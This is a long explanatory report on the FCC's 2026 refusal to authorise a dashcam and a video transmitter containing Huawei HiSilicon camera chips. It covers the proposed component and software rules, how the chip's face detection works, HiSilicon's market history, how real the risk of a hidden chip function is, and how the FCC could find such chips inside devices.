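The FCC rejected a ban on all components and a ban on software in the July order, but it reopened both questions in the second half of the document. It proposed to refuse any device that contains any component from a Covered List entity, even screws and nails. It asked whether such a rule would be simpler to follow, and whether the FCC has legal authority to regulate parts that can't cause interference.

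The FCC has now asked whether relying on a listed supplier is itself a security risk. It cited the President's National Security Strategy, which says the United States must never depend on an outside power for "core components". Treating dependence as a risk would be a considerable change from the component rule, which the FCC justified by what a compromised chip could do inside a device.

The FCC suggested a presumption against authorization as a milder option. An applicant could overcome it by showing that the device poses no unacceptable risk, perhaps because the part can't affect radio emissions. The FCC asked whether the applicant should have to provide "clear and convincing" evidence or only show that its case is more likely right than wrong.

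The FCC also asked whether to refuse devices with software or firmware from listed companies, or instead apply a similar presumption. Either version would apply to the dashcam that runs Huawei's code on another company's processor. The FCC then asked whether to prohibit people from downloading such software onto communications equipment, which would extend the restriction beyond the product as sold to what its owner later does with it.

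The FCC tentatively put the annual cost at under $50 million. It gave this upper limit in a passage mainly about software and firmware, though it also asked there about the cost of replacing components. 赖 reports the figure as an estimate of about $50 million for a ban on all parts from listed companies.

The FCC took comments on the proposals until 8 September and replies until 21 September. The ban on all components was still a proposal when 赖's article appeared on 24 October, two days after the first bans.

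## What is the Huawei chip, and what does its AI do?

The chip behind the bans is probably HiSilicon's Hi3516CV610 or a close relative. It is a system on a chip (SoC), which puts the processor, the video circuits and most of the other electronics a camera needs on a single piece of silicon. Tom's Hardware named this model the day after the bans, but the FCC apparently did not, since neither Smalley's nor 赖's summary of its announcement gives a chip model. According to Alta Densidad's *Estados Unidos bloquea cámaras y transmisores por llevar chips de Huawei* (2026), an article on a Spanish-language technology site, the FCC quoted HiSilicon's marketing for one of its chips. That doesn't establish that both devices contained that chip.

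The name "Smart Vision", which Tom's Hardware also uses, doesn't identify the chip, because HiSilicon gives that name to several chips. For example, HiSilicon's product brief *Hi3516DV500 高清智慧视觉 SoC* (2023) describes the Hi3516DV500 as a Smart Vision chip too. Even "Hi3516" names a platform with many variants, as the video surveillance publication IPVM explains in *How To See If Your Camera Uses Huawei Hisilicon Chips*.

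The best evidence of what the Hi3516CV610 does is HiSilicon's own brief, *Hi3516CV610 超高清智慧视觉 SoC* (2024). It describes the chip as made for the security camera market and lists built-in algorithms that detect faces, human figures, vehicles, parcels and pets. The marketing phrases the FCC quoted are close to a translation of those lines. The Chinese term for the market, 安防, is the trade's ordinary word for security and is often translated as "surveillance".

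HiSilicon may use the same sentences for other chips, though, and a dashcam and a video transmitter do different jobs. The brief describes the Hi3516CV610 as a chip for fixed and swivelling security cameras and doesn't mention dashcams or transmitters, but either product could still use it. The chip accepts digital video from another device as well as from an image sensor, so a transmitter could use it to compress video from a separate camera without running the AI.

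### What the chip contains

HiSilicon sells the Hi3516CV610 in seven versions and bases its description on the one called 20S:

| Feature | Hi3516CV610-20S |
|---|---|
| Processor | Two Arm Cortex-A7 cores at 950 MHz |
| Neural processing unit | 1 trillion operations a second (1 TOPS) |
| Working memory | 1 gigabit (128 megabytes), built in |
| Highest video resolution | 3840 × 2160 pixels (4K) at 20 frames a second, or about 6 megapixels at 30 |
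| Video compression | H.264, H.265 and the Chinese standard SVAC 3.0 |
| Camera inputs | Up to two image sensors |
| Network | Wired Ethernet built in; Wi-Fi through a separate module |
| Typical power use | About 1 watt |
| Size | 9 × 9 millimetres |

The chip's neural processing unit (NPU) runs the AI. It does many of a neural network's multiplications and additions at once, using much less power than an ordinary processor would for the same work.

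The cheaper 10B version has half the NPU speed and half the memory, and its maximum resolution is 2880 × 1620 pixels. Three other versions have no built-in memory, but a manufacturer can attach up to 512 megabytes to them. The model name alone is therefore not quite enough to determine what a particular camera can do.

The processor cores are modest because they mainly run the operating system and the camera maker's program, while specialised circuits process the video. HiSilicon had already used a pair of Cortex-A7 cores, at 900 MHz, in a camera chip it described in *Hi3516A V300 Professional Smart IP Camera SoC* (2019). The operating system is either Linux or OpenHarmony, an open-source system that began at Huawei. The chip also has circuits for encryption and a secure boot function that can stop the camera from starting with altered software.

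For Wi-Fi, HiSilicon lists only a connection where a manufacturer can attach a Wi-Fi module, which can come from another company. Tom's Hardware's description of the chip as "fully equipped with WiFi" is therefore misleading.

### One frame's journey through a dashcam

Suppose a dashcam with this chip records 30 frames a second at 3200 × 1800 pixels, or one every 33 milliseconds. Light from the road passes through the lens to the image sensor, which is separate from the chip. Each point on the sensor measures only red, green or blue light, so the raw frame is a mosaic of brightness values that would look wrong on a screen.

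The chip's image signal processor turns the mosaic into a picture. It fills in the missing colours at each point, corrects defective pixels and reduces noise. It can also merge two exposures to show both a dark tunnel and the bright road beyond it. HiSilicon advertises better images of faces and licence plates in poor light, which doesn't require the chip to identify the person or vehicle.

The chip can then make a smaller copy of the frame for the neural network, because a detector often needs a picture only a few hundred pixels across. HiSilicon's block diagram of the related Hi3516DV500 shows the image circuits, the AI circuits and the video compressor as separate blocks that share one memory. The full-size frame can go to the compressor while the NPU works on the smaller copy.

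A face detector is a neural network trained on many pictures in which people marked the faces. The training sets the numbers by which the network multiplies its input. In a typical detector, the early layers respond to edges and simple textures, and the later layers respond to combinations of these, such as two eyes above a mouth. For each of many positions and sizes in the picture, the network produces a score for how likely a face is to be there and four numbers that define a box around the possible face.

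The program discards most of these boxes. It removes those with scores below a threshold, and where several boxes overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest score. With a lower threshold, the program finds more faces but also produces more false alarms. It may also count a face on a roadside advertisement. The program is left with a short list of boxes and scores, without names.

The dashcam maker's software determines how the list is used. It can have boxes drawn around the faces, and the chip can add overlays in up to eight areas of the picture before compressing it. The software can also set the compressor to keep up to eight areas especially sharp. It could blur the faces, which requires detecting them first, or ignore the list.

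The last step is compression. At about one and a half bytes per pixel, the uncompressed video would come to roughly 260 megabytes a second. The compressor stores a complete picture now and then, and for the frames in between it stores mostly what has changed. HiSilicon says a 4-megapixel camera at 30 frames a second can store a whole day in 5 gigabytes, which is less than half a megabit a second. That is plausible for a fixed camera in a quiet corridor. A dashcam would need much more, because almost the whole picture changes as the car moves.

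The camera then saves the compressed video to a memory card, or sends it to another device over Ethernet or through a Wi-Fi module. The face detector runs entirely inside the camera, so it doesn't need a network connection.

### How much of the NPU a face detector needs

Take a detector that needs one billion operations for each frame. At 30 frames a second it needs:

1 billion × 30 = 30 billion operations a second

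The NPU's stated speed is 1,000 billion operations a second. The detector would use 3 per cent of that capacity, taking one millisecond of the 33 available for each frame. On the slower 10B version, it would use 6 per cent.

In practice the share would be larger. An NPU reaches its stated speed only when all its arithmetic units are busy, and they often wait for data from memory. If this one reached a fifth of its stated speed, the share would be 15 per cent. Developers also sometimes count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while chip companies usually count two. If the detector's one billion operations were counted the developers' way, the share would double to 30 per cent.

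Even then, face detection would be easy for the chip, which uses about a watt. The NPU could process every frame and have capacity left for a second network, such as one that detects vehicles. A manufacturer could reduce the load further by running the detector on every fifth frame and tracking the faces with a simpler method in between.

### Detection, tracking and recognition

The three face functions build on one another, and HiSilicon does not claim all of them for this chip:

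| Function | What it requires | HiSilicon's claim for the Hi3516CV610 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A network trained to find faces | Built in |
| Tracking | Software that matches boxes from one frame to the next | Listed as a general video function, without mention of faces |
| Recognition | A second network, a stored set of known faces, and software that compares them | Not mentioned |

A simple tracker compares the boxes in each new frame with those in the previous one. If two boxes overlap heavily, it treats them as the same face and gives them the same number, so a face keeps its number as it crosses the picture. If the person leaves and comes back a minute later, the tracker assigns a new number, because it has no record of what the face looked like.

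To recognize a face, a second network converts the picture of it into a list of perhaps 512 numbers. Its developers train it to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people. The software then compares the new list with the lists it has stored and reports a match if one is close enough. A dashcam could name a passer-by only if somebody had already loaded that person's name along with a photograph of them, or the numbers derived from one.

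The NPU is probably fast enough for this. At one byte per number, the lists for 10,000 people would occupy about 5 megabytes, a small part of the chip's memory, and comparing a new face with all of them would take about 5 million multiplications. HiSilicon says the NPU supports more than a hundred common algorithms, so a camera maker could presumably add its own recognition network. Independent developers can program the chip too. EEWorld, an electronics site, lists a development board for it and links to a software kit.

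Distance would be a bigger obstacle in a car. A 4K dashcam with a 120-degree view would capture a scene about 69 metres wide at a distance of 20 metres. A face 15 centimetres wide would be about 8 pixels across, far too small to recognise reliably. At 5 metres it would be about 33 pixels across, which is still poor for recognition.

HiSilicon does advertise face recognition for some of its other chips. HiSilicon's *Hi3536AV100 解码AI处理器* (2021) claims both face detection and face recognition for a processor with an NPU four times as fast. That chip can decode 20 high-definition video streams at once, which suits a recorder connected to many cameras. Recognition makes sense there because one stored set of faces can serve every camera.

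A server can also do the recognition, using another company's chips. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* describes a surveillance system from Huawei and the Chinese AI company Megvii. According to a document from the two companies, it ran on Tesla P4 processors from the American company Nvidia. A camera without any AI could supply the video for such a system if the picture was good enough. So even though the Hi3516CV610's brief doesn't mention recognition, a passer-by has little protection if the camera sends its video elsewhere.

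### Camera chips from other companies

Face detection doesn't set HiSilicon's chip apart. Home devices and autofocus systems use it too, as Alta Densidad points out. American companies sell chips for the same kinds of product, and at least one of them promotes more intrusive uses:

| Chip | Company | Stated performance | Advertised use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi3516CV610 | HiSilicon, China | 1 TOPS; 4K at 20 frames a second | Security cameras, with built-in face detection |
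| QCS610 | Qualcomm, United States | 1 TOPS | Security cameras, dashcams and body cameras |
| CV52S | Ambarella, United States | 4K at 60 frames a second | Security cameras that need to identify faces or licence plates |

Qualcomm lists the same AI speed for the QCS610 as HiSilicon does for the Hi3516CV610. It also supports common software frameworks that let a camera maker load its own neural networks, such as a face detector. In a product brief, Qualcomm (2020) lists dashcams among the QCS610's uses, but HiSilicon does not list them in its brief for the Hi3516CV610.

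Vision Systems Design's *AI-enabled systems-on-chip designed for security, AIoT, and smart city applications* describes the Ambarella chip as one for cameras that must "identify individuals or objects, like faces or license plates", which goes well beyond finding a face. The component rule would not block a dashcam with this chip, because Ambarella is not a Covered List entity.

Chinese competitors offer similar functions. Sophgo's *Artificial intelligent vision processor CV1835* describes a chip for network cameras and lists paying by face among its uses. Paying by face requires facial recognition to identify whose account to charge.

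These figures don't show which chip is best, because companies measure TOPS under different conditions and a detector's actual speed also depends on memory and software. But a manufacturer that has to give up the HiSilicon chip can find the same AI functions in other chips, although it would have to adapt its circuit board and rewrite part of its software.

### HiSilicon's lead, collapse and return

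HiSilicon was once the dominant supplier of chips for surveillance cameras. The Chinese brokerage Southwest Securities estimated its share of the world market at 60 per cent in 2018. Its chips were common in other companies' cameras. IPVM found one in every camera it had taken apart from the Chinese manufacturer Uniview, and was not surprised, because Uniview was in effect a spin-out of a Huawei business.

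In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, which restricted HiSilicon's access to American chip-design software. In 2020 the Department of Commerce extended the controls to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology. HiSilicon relies on other companies to manufacture the chips it designs, so the 2020 controls cut it off from its main manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. By 2021 HiSilicon's share of the surveillance market had dropped to 3.9 per cent, according to the consultancy Frost & Sullivan. The two estimates come from different firms, which may define the market differently, but that could hardly explain such a large fall.

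HiSilicon began shipping surveillance chips again in 2023, this time made in Chinese factories. Reuters' *Huawei unit ships Chinese-made surveillance chips in fresh comeback sign* (September 2023) relies on unnamed sources. One said that at least some of the customers were Chinese, and another said that surveillance chips are "relatively easy to manufacture compared to smartphone processors". That helps explain why HiSilicon could return to this market using Chinese factories. It also needed design software, and Huawei had announced breakthroughs in its own tools in March 2023.

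The recovery was still partial two years later. *U.S. Conducts Broad Removal of Millions of Chinese Electronic Products* (GMT8 Press, October 2025) cites industry sources who placed HiSilicon among the three main suppliers of camera chips in China's security industry. They said HiSilicon supplied some of the high-end products, while Fullhan Microelectronics and another supplier shared much of the rest. Cameras associated with Hikvision mostly used Fullhan chips.

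A shortage of memory and camera processors in 2026 gave HiSilicon an opportunity. RFID世界网's *海思甩出Hi3516CV710新牌* (2026), published on a Chinese trade site on 20 November, says that HiSilicon used its supply advantage to win back several leading customers and that its market share had visibly risen. The size of the recovery is uncertain because the article gives no percentage and its tone is enthusiastic about the company.

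The same article describes the Hi3516CV610's successor, the Hi3516CV710, which HiSilicon exhibited at a security trade fair in Beijing. It has an NPU speed of 1.6 TOPS, according to an unnamed industry source, and moves some image processing from the NPU to dedicated circuits. It typically uses 30 milliwatts in a low-power mode that keeps the camera monitoring for events. HiSilicon is aiming it at action cameras, pet cameras and recorders worn around the neck, as well as security cameras.

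## Does a Huawei chip make a camera a security risk?

A Huawei chip could make a camera less safe, because the chip handles every picture before any software can encrypt it. But nobody appears to have published evidence that HiSilicon has built a camera chip to spy or to fail on command. Most of the serious flaws that researchers have documented in HiSilicon-based cameras and recorders were in other companies' software. The danger also depends on the product, since a chip in an always-online dashcam could do far more harm than the same chip in one that only records to a memory card.

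### The FCC's argument

The FCC's technical case in the July order comes down to four claims:

1. A chip with logic runs its own code beneath the device's operating system.
2. A flaw or hidden function at that level can defeat the encryption and other protections above it.
3. Such a defect is very hard to find or repair, and may last as long as the device.
4. A company that the US government already considers an unacceptable risk made the chip.

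Chris McGuire supplied part of this argument and also told the FCC that a Huawei chip inside a device carries the same risk as a Huawei device.

The FCC's own wording is less consistent. The agency finds the risks "essentially the same" in one paragraph and "the same or substantially similar" in another. Elsewhere it writes that the harm a compromised chip could do depends on its "function, privileges, and integration into the device". The rule does not account for those differences. Commissioner Olivia Trusty voted for it, but *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026) claims only that a single compromised component can undermine an otherwise compliant device "in some cases".

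The claim about code beneath the operating system is sound. *How To Tame Your Unicorn*, a 2021 study of Huawei smartphones, describes modern phone chips as running their cellular radio firmware within "a maze of companion cores". A camera chip is simpler, but before Linux starts, it too runs code that its designer built in permanently. HiSilicon also gives equipment makers an operating system kernel and the chip's drivers, according to Huawei's *Security Notice* of September 2020. A dashcam maker may therefore write only the top layer of its product's software.

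A hidden function in the chip could get around the dashcam maker's protections. The maker can encrypt the recordings, but the chip has to process the picture first and often does the encrypting too.

### What researchers have built, and what they have found

The FCC supports its argument with footnotes citing about ten studies, security reports and government documents. The evidence includes laboratory demonstrations and attacks on real products, which support different conclusions.

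The best-known laboratory example is the 2016 "A2" study, in which Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan added a tiny circuit to the layout of a processor and had the chip manufactured. The circuit contains a capacitor, which stores electric charge. Each time a particular wire in the processor switches, a little charge flows into the capacitor. In normal use the charge leaks away, but a program that makes the wire switch often enough can fill the capacitor faster than it drains. Once the charge passes a threshold, the circuit changes the stored bit that determines whether a program has full control of the processor, so an ordinary program can gain full control.

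The attack worked on the finished chips. Routine testing would be unlikely to reveal the malicious circuit, because it is about as small as a single logic gate and does nothing until a program runs an unusual sequence of instructions.

In the A2 scenario, however, the attacker works at the factory and the chip's designer is the victim. HiSilicon designs its own chips, so it could include a hidden function in the design itself. The study therefore supports McGuire's point, which the FCC adopted, that "a single actor anywhere in the design or fabrication chain" can compromise a chip. But a factory could alter an American company's chip in the same way, and the component rule would not apply unless the factory belonged to a Covered List entity.

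The cases from real products are different:

- In 2017 Intel disclosed mistakes in the firmware of its Management Engine, a small separate processor that runs beneath Windows on many PCs.
- In 2018 the security company ESET described LoJax, malicious code that a Russian hacking group had written into the start-up firmware of PCs. It survived when the owner reinstalled the operating system or replaced the disk.
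- In 2022 attackers used a program called AcidRain to erase the memory of satellite modems in Europe.
- In 2023 Google's Project Zero reported flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems. With the worst of them, an attacker who knew only a victim's phone number could take over the phone's modem.

The Intel and Samsung flaws show how much damage a defect beneath the operating system can do. But they were accidents, and both companies could fix them with firmware updates, so a defect at this level isn't always permanent. In the other two cases, outsiders loaded malicious software onto devices already in use. The FCC cites AcidRain to show that compromised logic in hardware can let attackers erase data and disrupt communications, but the AcidRain attackers didn't need a compromised chip.

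None of these real cases involved a chipmaker planting a hidden function in a product it sold. That is only mildly reassuring, because the laboratory work also shows why such a function could go unnoticed.

Checking a chip thoroughly means removing its layers one at a time, photographing each under an electron microscope and comparing the images with the intended design. This destroys the chip, and only HiSilicon has the complete design. Finding nothing wrong with one chip also would not show that the next batch is safe.

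The FCC adds that antivirus programs and firewalls are generally not designed to detect malicious circuits. This holds for a dormant circuit, but if the circuit began sending video to someone, a firewall could record that the camera had contacted an unfamiliar server. The FCC's claim is therefore strongest for sabotage, where a chip might do nothing detectable until it fails.

### Known flaws in HiSilicon-based products

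Researchers have found many security holes in products with HiSilicon chips, and in the best-documented cases it is possible to tell whose code was at fault:

| Date | Products | Main problem | Who supplied the faulty software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Devices with Hi3516 chips | Memory error in a video streaming server | HiSilicon |
| February 2020 | Video recorders and cameras | Hidden way to open a remote command line | Xiongmai |
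| September 2020 | Video encoders with Hi3520D chips | Built-in administrator password, unprotected video stream | New Orange |
| December 2025 | Xiongmai XM530 cameras | Live video available without a password | Xiongmai |

In February 2020 a researcher disclosed that anyone with network access to certain recorders could send them a special command that switched on Telnet, an old service for controlling a machine remotely. The attacker could then log in with a default password and take full control. The researcher first blamed HiSilicon. Huawei's *Security Notice* (2020) of 5 February denied this and attributed the fault to an equipment maker's application, not to the chip or to HiSilicon's software development kit, the package of drivers and sample code supplied with the chip. The researcher then corrected the report. Hangzhou Xiongmai Technology, a Chinese company whose software many camera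 brands use, acknowledged the flaw later that month.

Huawei was right about the flaw, but its reply shows that HiSilicon had a small part in the problem. The sample code in HiSilicon's kit included Telnet and other developer tools. HiSilicon left Telnet off by default, set no password and told customers to remove it before selling their products. Huawei called this normal practice among chip companies and said it had removed such services from its own equipment, but the arrangement depended on every customer following the instructions.

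The September 2020 case is closer to the two products that the FCC blocked. A video encoder compresses the picture from a camera or computer and sends it over a network, which is much of what a video transmitter does. Kojenov (2020), in *Backdoors and other vulnerabilities in HiSilicon based hardware video encoders*, examined encoders from three companies and concluded that at least a dozen companies sold very similar devices. He found several hundred of these devices exposed on the public internet.

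All of the flaws were in one program, which handled the encoder's web page and video streams. They let an attacker read files, install malicious firmware or crash the device. An owner could set a secret address for the video stream, but the encoder ignored it and sent the video to anyone, whatever address they typed. Kojenov considered most of the flaws careless mistakes, but he called one, a fixed administrator password, an intentional backdoor.

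Two days later, Huawei responded to each flaw in the report and attributed them all to the equipment makers' applications. Kojenov's findings support that, since he traced the program to New Orange, a Chinese company that used HiSilicon's chips. The backdoor was real, but the evidence suggests it came from New Orange rather than Huawei.

Neither case proves that the chips are safe. Kojenov examined the application, not the chips, and an investigator who finds an obvious way in through the software has no need to look for a hidden one in the hardware.

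HiSilicon's own software has had at least one serious flaw. CVELogic's *hisilicon CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List*, a catalogue of publicly reported flaws, describes a buffer overflow in a streaming server that HiSilicon provided for Hi3516 models. This means the program accepts more data than it has reserved space for, and an attacker can sometimes use the excess to crash it or take it over, in this case without logging in. The Hi3516CV610 came out about five years later, and nothing indicates that it has the same fault. The catalogue lists only three flaws under HiSilicon's name, but that is weak evidence of quality, because researchers usually report a flaw under the name of the company that sold the camera.

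According to Aviatrix, a network security company, a flaw disclosed in December 2025 lets strangers watch live video from Xiongmai's XM530 cameras because 31 of their network functions don't require a password. Instructions for exploiting it became public in April 2026, and Xiongmai had not provided a fix. The XM530 appears to be named after a chip that Xiongmai sells as its own. If so, the same software company produced a similar flaw five years later without a HiSilicon chip, and the component rule would not address it.

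Repairs are slow because the supply chain is complex, which also makes blame hard to assign. Sarvepalli, who coordinated the response to Kojenov's findings at the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for security flaws, wrote that this complexity made it difficult to identify the affected encoders and notify the right companies. Only one of the companies that Kojenov and the centre contacted responded promptly. Sarvepalli advised owners to keep the encoders behind a firewall, which would protect them against most strangers regardless of who made the chip.

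A manufacturer can also use secure boot, in which the chip checks the software before running it, but this doesn't always work. In *Reverse Engineering Dahua NVR/XVR Devices and Breaking Their Boot Security*, Vázquez Blanco found ways past such barriers in two Dahua video recorders. Even when secure boot works, it protects the owner against outsiders who change the software, but not against the company that designed the chip.

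### Is a Huawei chip as risky as a Huawei device?

McGuire's comparison goes too far for most ordinary cameras. If Huawei sold a dashcam, it would normally also write the phone app, run the servers that store the video and send out software updates. It could view customers' recordings without tampering with the chip, and could add a spying function at any time.

A company that only supplies the chip has none of these easy options. HiSilicon would have to build the hidden function in before selling the chip, often without knowing which product it would go into or where that product would be used. Or it could add the function to a later version of its software kit and wait for the device maker to install it. The hidden code would also have to work alongside an application that HiSilicon had not written.

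The gap narrows when the dashcam maker is a small firm that uses HiSilicon's kit almost unchanged. It also narrows if the attacker is a state that can plan years ahead and needs only a few of the chips to end up somewhere useful. Some chips have probably reached such places. In an older NZ Herald feature, the marketing director of a company that dealt in devices with HiSilicon chips said it probably sold them to government institutions but didn't have "good visibility".

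The FCC's wording therefore matters. The agency writes "comparable" in one place and "essentially the same" in another. "Comparable" fits a chip that handles all of a camera's pictures, but even that word is doubtful for a minor chip in the same camera.

### The argument from Chinese law

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep what they know about it secret. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask them for the help they need. Critics of Huawei conclude that, even if the company wanted to protect its customers, the Chinese state could order it to put a hidden function in a chip or hand over technical details that would help in attacking one.

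A Chinese regulation on security flaws may be more important in practice. Since September 2021, it has required makers of network products to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. An intelligence agency that saw those reports could use accidental flaws to break into cameras before the owners received a fix, without anyone having to plant a flaw.

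In its reply of February 2020, Huawei stated that the company and its affiliates, including HiSilicon, had never placed backdoors in products and would never let anyone else do so. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he would refuse if asked to allow it. Huawei also gave the FCC a 2018 opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which concluded that Chinese law does not empower the state to make equipment manufacturers install backdoors.

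Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording of the statutes matters less than whether a company could in practice resist the Chinese government, since no independent court would stop the government. His objection is more persuasive. The secrecy duty also makes Huawei's denials hard to rely on, since a company under a secret order would have to issue the same denials. But these arguments concern what the state could demand, and aren't evidence that it has made such demands of HiSilicon.

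The legal argument applies as much to Xiongmai, Sophgo and every other chip company in China as it does to Huawei, because the intelligence law covers them all equally. Yet the component rule allows most of the other companies' chips. Someone who finds the argument convincing should probably prefer the broader ban that Feith and Sobolik suggested.

The FCC does not mention the intelligence law in its reasoning about components. It relies on the Covered List for the judgement that Huawei can't be trusted. The order gives no new evidence about Huawei's conduct.

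Others have offered evidence about the companies on the list, not all of it relevant to chips. FDD (2026), for example, notes that ZTE agreed to pay $1.19 billion for violating US sanctions on Iran and North Korea, and that in 2012 it disclosed vulnerabilities in some of its phones that outside experts called "highly unusual". The sanctions case shows that ZTE was willing to break American law, and the phone flaws are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but neither concerns HiSilicon or a camera chip.

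### What the chip could do in a dashcam or a video transmitter

The FCC doesn't appear to have published a test of either blocked device, and other researchers can't do their own while the products remain unnamed. It is not even public whether the dashcam had a cellular connection. A chip with a hidden function would have very different opportunities in different designs:

| Design | What a hostile chip could do | What else the attacker would need |
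|---|---|---|
| Dashcam with only a memory card | Delete or damage recordings, or stop working | Someone to collect the card, if the aim is to steal video |
| Dashcam that connects to a phone over Wi-Fi | Send video or harmful data to the phone | A flaw in the phone, or help from the dashcam's app |
| Dashcam with a cellular connection | Send video and location across the internet | A server to receive them |
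| Transmitter with a direct radio link | Weaken the encryption of the live picture | A receiver within range |
| Transmitter on an office or studio network | Send the picture out, or attack other machines | A way through the firewall |

The dashcam with only a memory card poses almost no spying risk because it cannot transmit its video. A chip could still be set to fail on a certain date. That would inconvenience a driver who needed the recording after a crash, but it is hard to see how it would threaten national security unless a great many devices more important than dashcams used the same chip.

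A hostile chip in a Wi-Fi dashcam would have to send data out through the phone. The dashcam's app would have to accept the data and pass it on, and HiSilicon doesn't write the app. In a more sophisticated attack, the chip could produce a malformed video that exploited a mistake in the phone's decoder. Decoding compressed video is complicated (the specification for H.264, one common format, runs to 800 pages), and phones usually leave it to specialised circuits with privileged access to the rest of the system. This attack would take considerable skill, and a phone update could block it.

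A cellular dashcam offers the best opportunity for spying through a Huawei chip. It films wherever the car goes and usually tracks its location. Its owner expects it to use data, so a little extra traffic might go unnoticed. The obvious targets would be cars that regularly visit a military base or a laboratory. For most spies, though, the dashcam company's servers would be an easier target, and the chip rule doesn't regulate where those servers are or who runs them.

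The video transmitter is the less obvious risk. If it sends its picture straight to a nearby receiver, it may never connect to the internet, in which case the chip can't send the picture to China. But the chip could generate encryption keys that look random but that its designer can predict. Someone in the next building who can predict the keys could then record the signal and watch it, and a firewall wouldn't detect this because the transmitter would have sent nothing unusual. The FCC gave a compromised encryption chip as an example when it rejected CTIA's narrower test.

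A transmitter on a network would also be exposed to the faults that Kojenov found in the encoders. Those faults are more likely than a hidden circuit to harm the transmitter's owner, because a stranger can exploit them today with published tools.

### Whether face detection adds to the risk

Face detection could help a spy reduce the amount of data that a camera has to send. Suppose a dashcam records at 8 megabits a second, or 3.6 gigabytes an hour. An owner or mobile operator would probably notice if it uploaded all of that. If the chip instead cut out 200 faces an hour and saved each as a 10-kilobyte picture, the total would be:

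200 × 10 kilobytes = 2 megabytes an hour

That is 1,800 times less data than the full video, and small enough to hide among ordinary traffic. Many of the faces would be too small or blurred to recognise, but a server could run recognition on the rest.

The advantage is limited, because a chip without any AI could send one 50-kilobyte still picture every ten seconds. That would be 18 megabytes an hour, a two-hundredth of the full video. The pictures would also show number plates, buildings and roads, which might be more useful than the faces of passers-by to a spy interested in a military base. Face detection doesn't help a chip sabotage a device or weaken its encryption.

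If there is a good reason to keep this chip out of a dashcam, it is that Huawei designed the parts nobody else can inspect. Brendan Carr's warning about "surveillance chips" therefore puts the emphasis in the wrong place. The functions HiSilicon advertises are common in camera chips, and a company that wanted to hide a spying function would be unlikely to advertise it.

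## How can the FCC tell whose chips are inside a device?

For most devices, the FCC relies on the company applying for approval to say whose chips are inside. Laboratories measure radio emissions, which don't reveal who designed a chip, and applicants don't have to submit a full list of parts and their producers. The FCC wrote in its July order that its certification records were "not designed to capture this information".

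The FCC could still learn of a HiSilicon chip from the applicant's own statement, photographs in the application, a reviewer's questions, an inspection after approval or a complaint. Nobody outside the FCC seems to know which of these revealed the chips in the dashcam and the transmitter. 赖 notes that the FCC's announcement mentions neither a disclosure by the applicants nor the photographs.

### What the applicant signs

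Applicants for certification still sign the statements the FCC introduced in 2022, on whether the device is covered equipment and whether the applicant is on the Covered List. They must also name an agent in the United States who can receive legal papers.

It's unclear what applicants certify about chips when they sign these statements. Fraser's *Understanding FCC Equipment Authorization Requirements Under 986446 D01 Covered Equipment Guidance v04*, on a test laboratory's website, describes the signed statement as certifying that the device is not covered equipment under section 2.903. That section now contains the component rule, so an applicant who signs arguably vouches for the chips too, and 赖 understands the new requirement this way. But a dashcam with a HiSilicon chip is not itself on the Covered List. If the form still refers only to "covered equipment", the dashcam's maker could sign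 and later argue that the statement was true.

The FCC's Office of Engineering and Technology could settle this in its guidance. In July the commissioners told the office to inform the TCBs about the component rule, answer questions about which parts are logic-bearing, and set up a procedure for recognising exempt applications. It does not appear to have published a new version of the guidance that Fraser describes. It may have advised the TCBs directly, in which case a manufacturer would have to ask its TCB what the statement now means.

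### The penalty for a false statement

To revoke an approval over a false statement, the FCC normally has to follow the procedure for revoking a radio station's licence, which requires a hearing unless the holder waives it. Since 2022 it has had a faster procedure for companies that falsely state their equipment isn't covered.

The FCC first used the faster procedure against a drone company in July 2026. According to the FCC's *Chairman Carr Announces National Security Enforcement Actions* (2026), Odyssey Robot got approval for a drone and its controller by claiming that they weren't covered, and named a Texas company as the assembler. That company recycles electronics and had no record of dealings with Odyssey. The assembler's name was the only detail the FCC had to check, and its rules hadn't required Odyssey to provide it.

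A company can also face a fine. In 2024 the FCC proposed fining Eken, a foreign maker of doorbell cameras, about $730,000, the legal maximum, for giving false information about its US agent. Eken had not responded to the FCC's first attempts to investigate. The FCC says applicants have given false names and addresses for their agents in several cases, so a fine may not worry a company with no staff or money in the United States. Losing the approval is probably the stronger threat, because shops and importers then can't legally handle the product.

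It's uncertain whether the FCC could use the faster procedure against a company that hid a HiSilicon chip, for the same reason the statement itself is unclear. The FCC has proposed extending the procedure to any wilful false statement in an application, which would remove the doubt. A company that didn't know about the chip would have a better defence. Federal law normally entitles the holder of an approval to a written warning and a chance to comply before an agency starts revoking the approval, although the agency can skip both if public safety requires it.

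### What a reviewer can see

Applicants for certification must submit photographs of the inside of the device. HiSilicon normally prints its name or a model number beginning with "Hi" on its chips, so a reviewer who knows the company's products could recognise one from a sharp picture of the circuit board. The reviewer would miss it if a heat sink covered the chip, the picture was blurred or somebody had removed the marking. The circuit description may also name the main processor.

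TCBs have not always checked applications closely. In the FCC's case against the Shenzhen laboratory, all 40 products with duplicated test results had FCC IDs, so TCBs had presumably approved them. For example, a pair of wireless earbuds and a small desktop computer had identical results. A TCB that saw only one of the duplicates might have had no reason to be suspicious, but a reviewer who doesn't notice that a computer's test results belong to earbuds may not examine the markings on a chip either.

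In the two October cases, the FCC's most likely source was the application. The FCC quoted HiSilicon's marketing, so someone at the agency probably knew the chip's model or at least its product line. The applicants may have named the chip, or a TCB may have recognised it in the photographs and asked the Office of Engineering and Technology what to do. A question from a TCB would also explain why the office made the decision.

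### Inspections and complaints after approval

Once a device is on sale, a TCB or the FCC can obtain a sample and examine it. This is called post-market surveillance, and it has traditionally been used to check radio emissions. To look for a HiSilicon chip, an inspector has to open the case and perhaps remove a heat sink or metal shield.

The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026) revised these inspections on 30 April 2026. The order also set up confidential channels for people in the industry to report violations or security threats, according to the FCC (2026) summary in the Federal Register. A competitor that takes apart a rival's camera, or an engineer at a laboratory, could use such a channel to report the chip inside.

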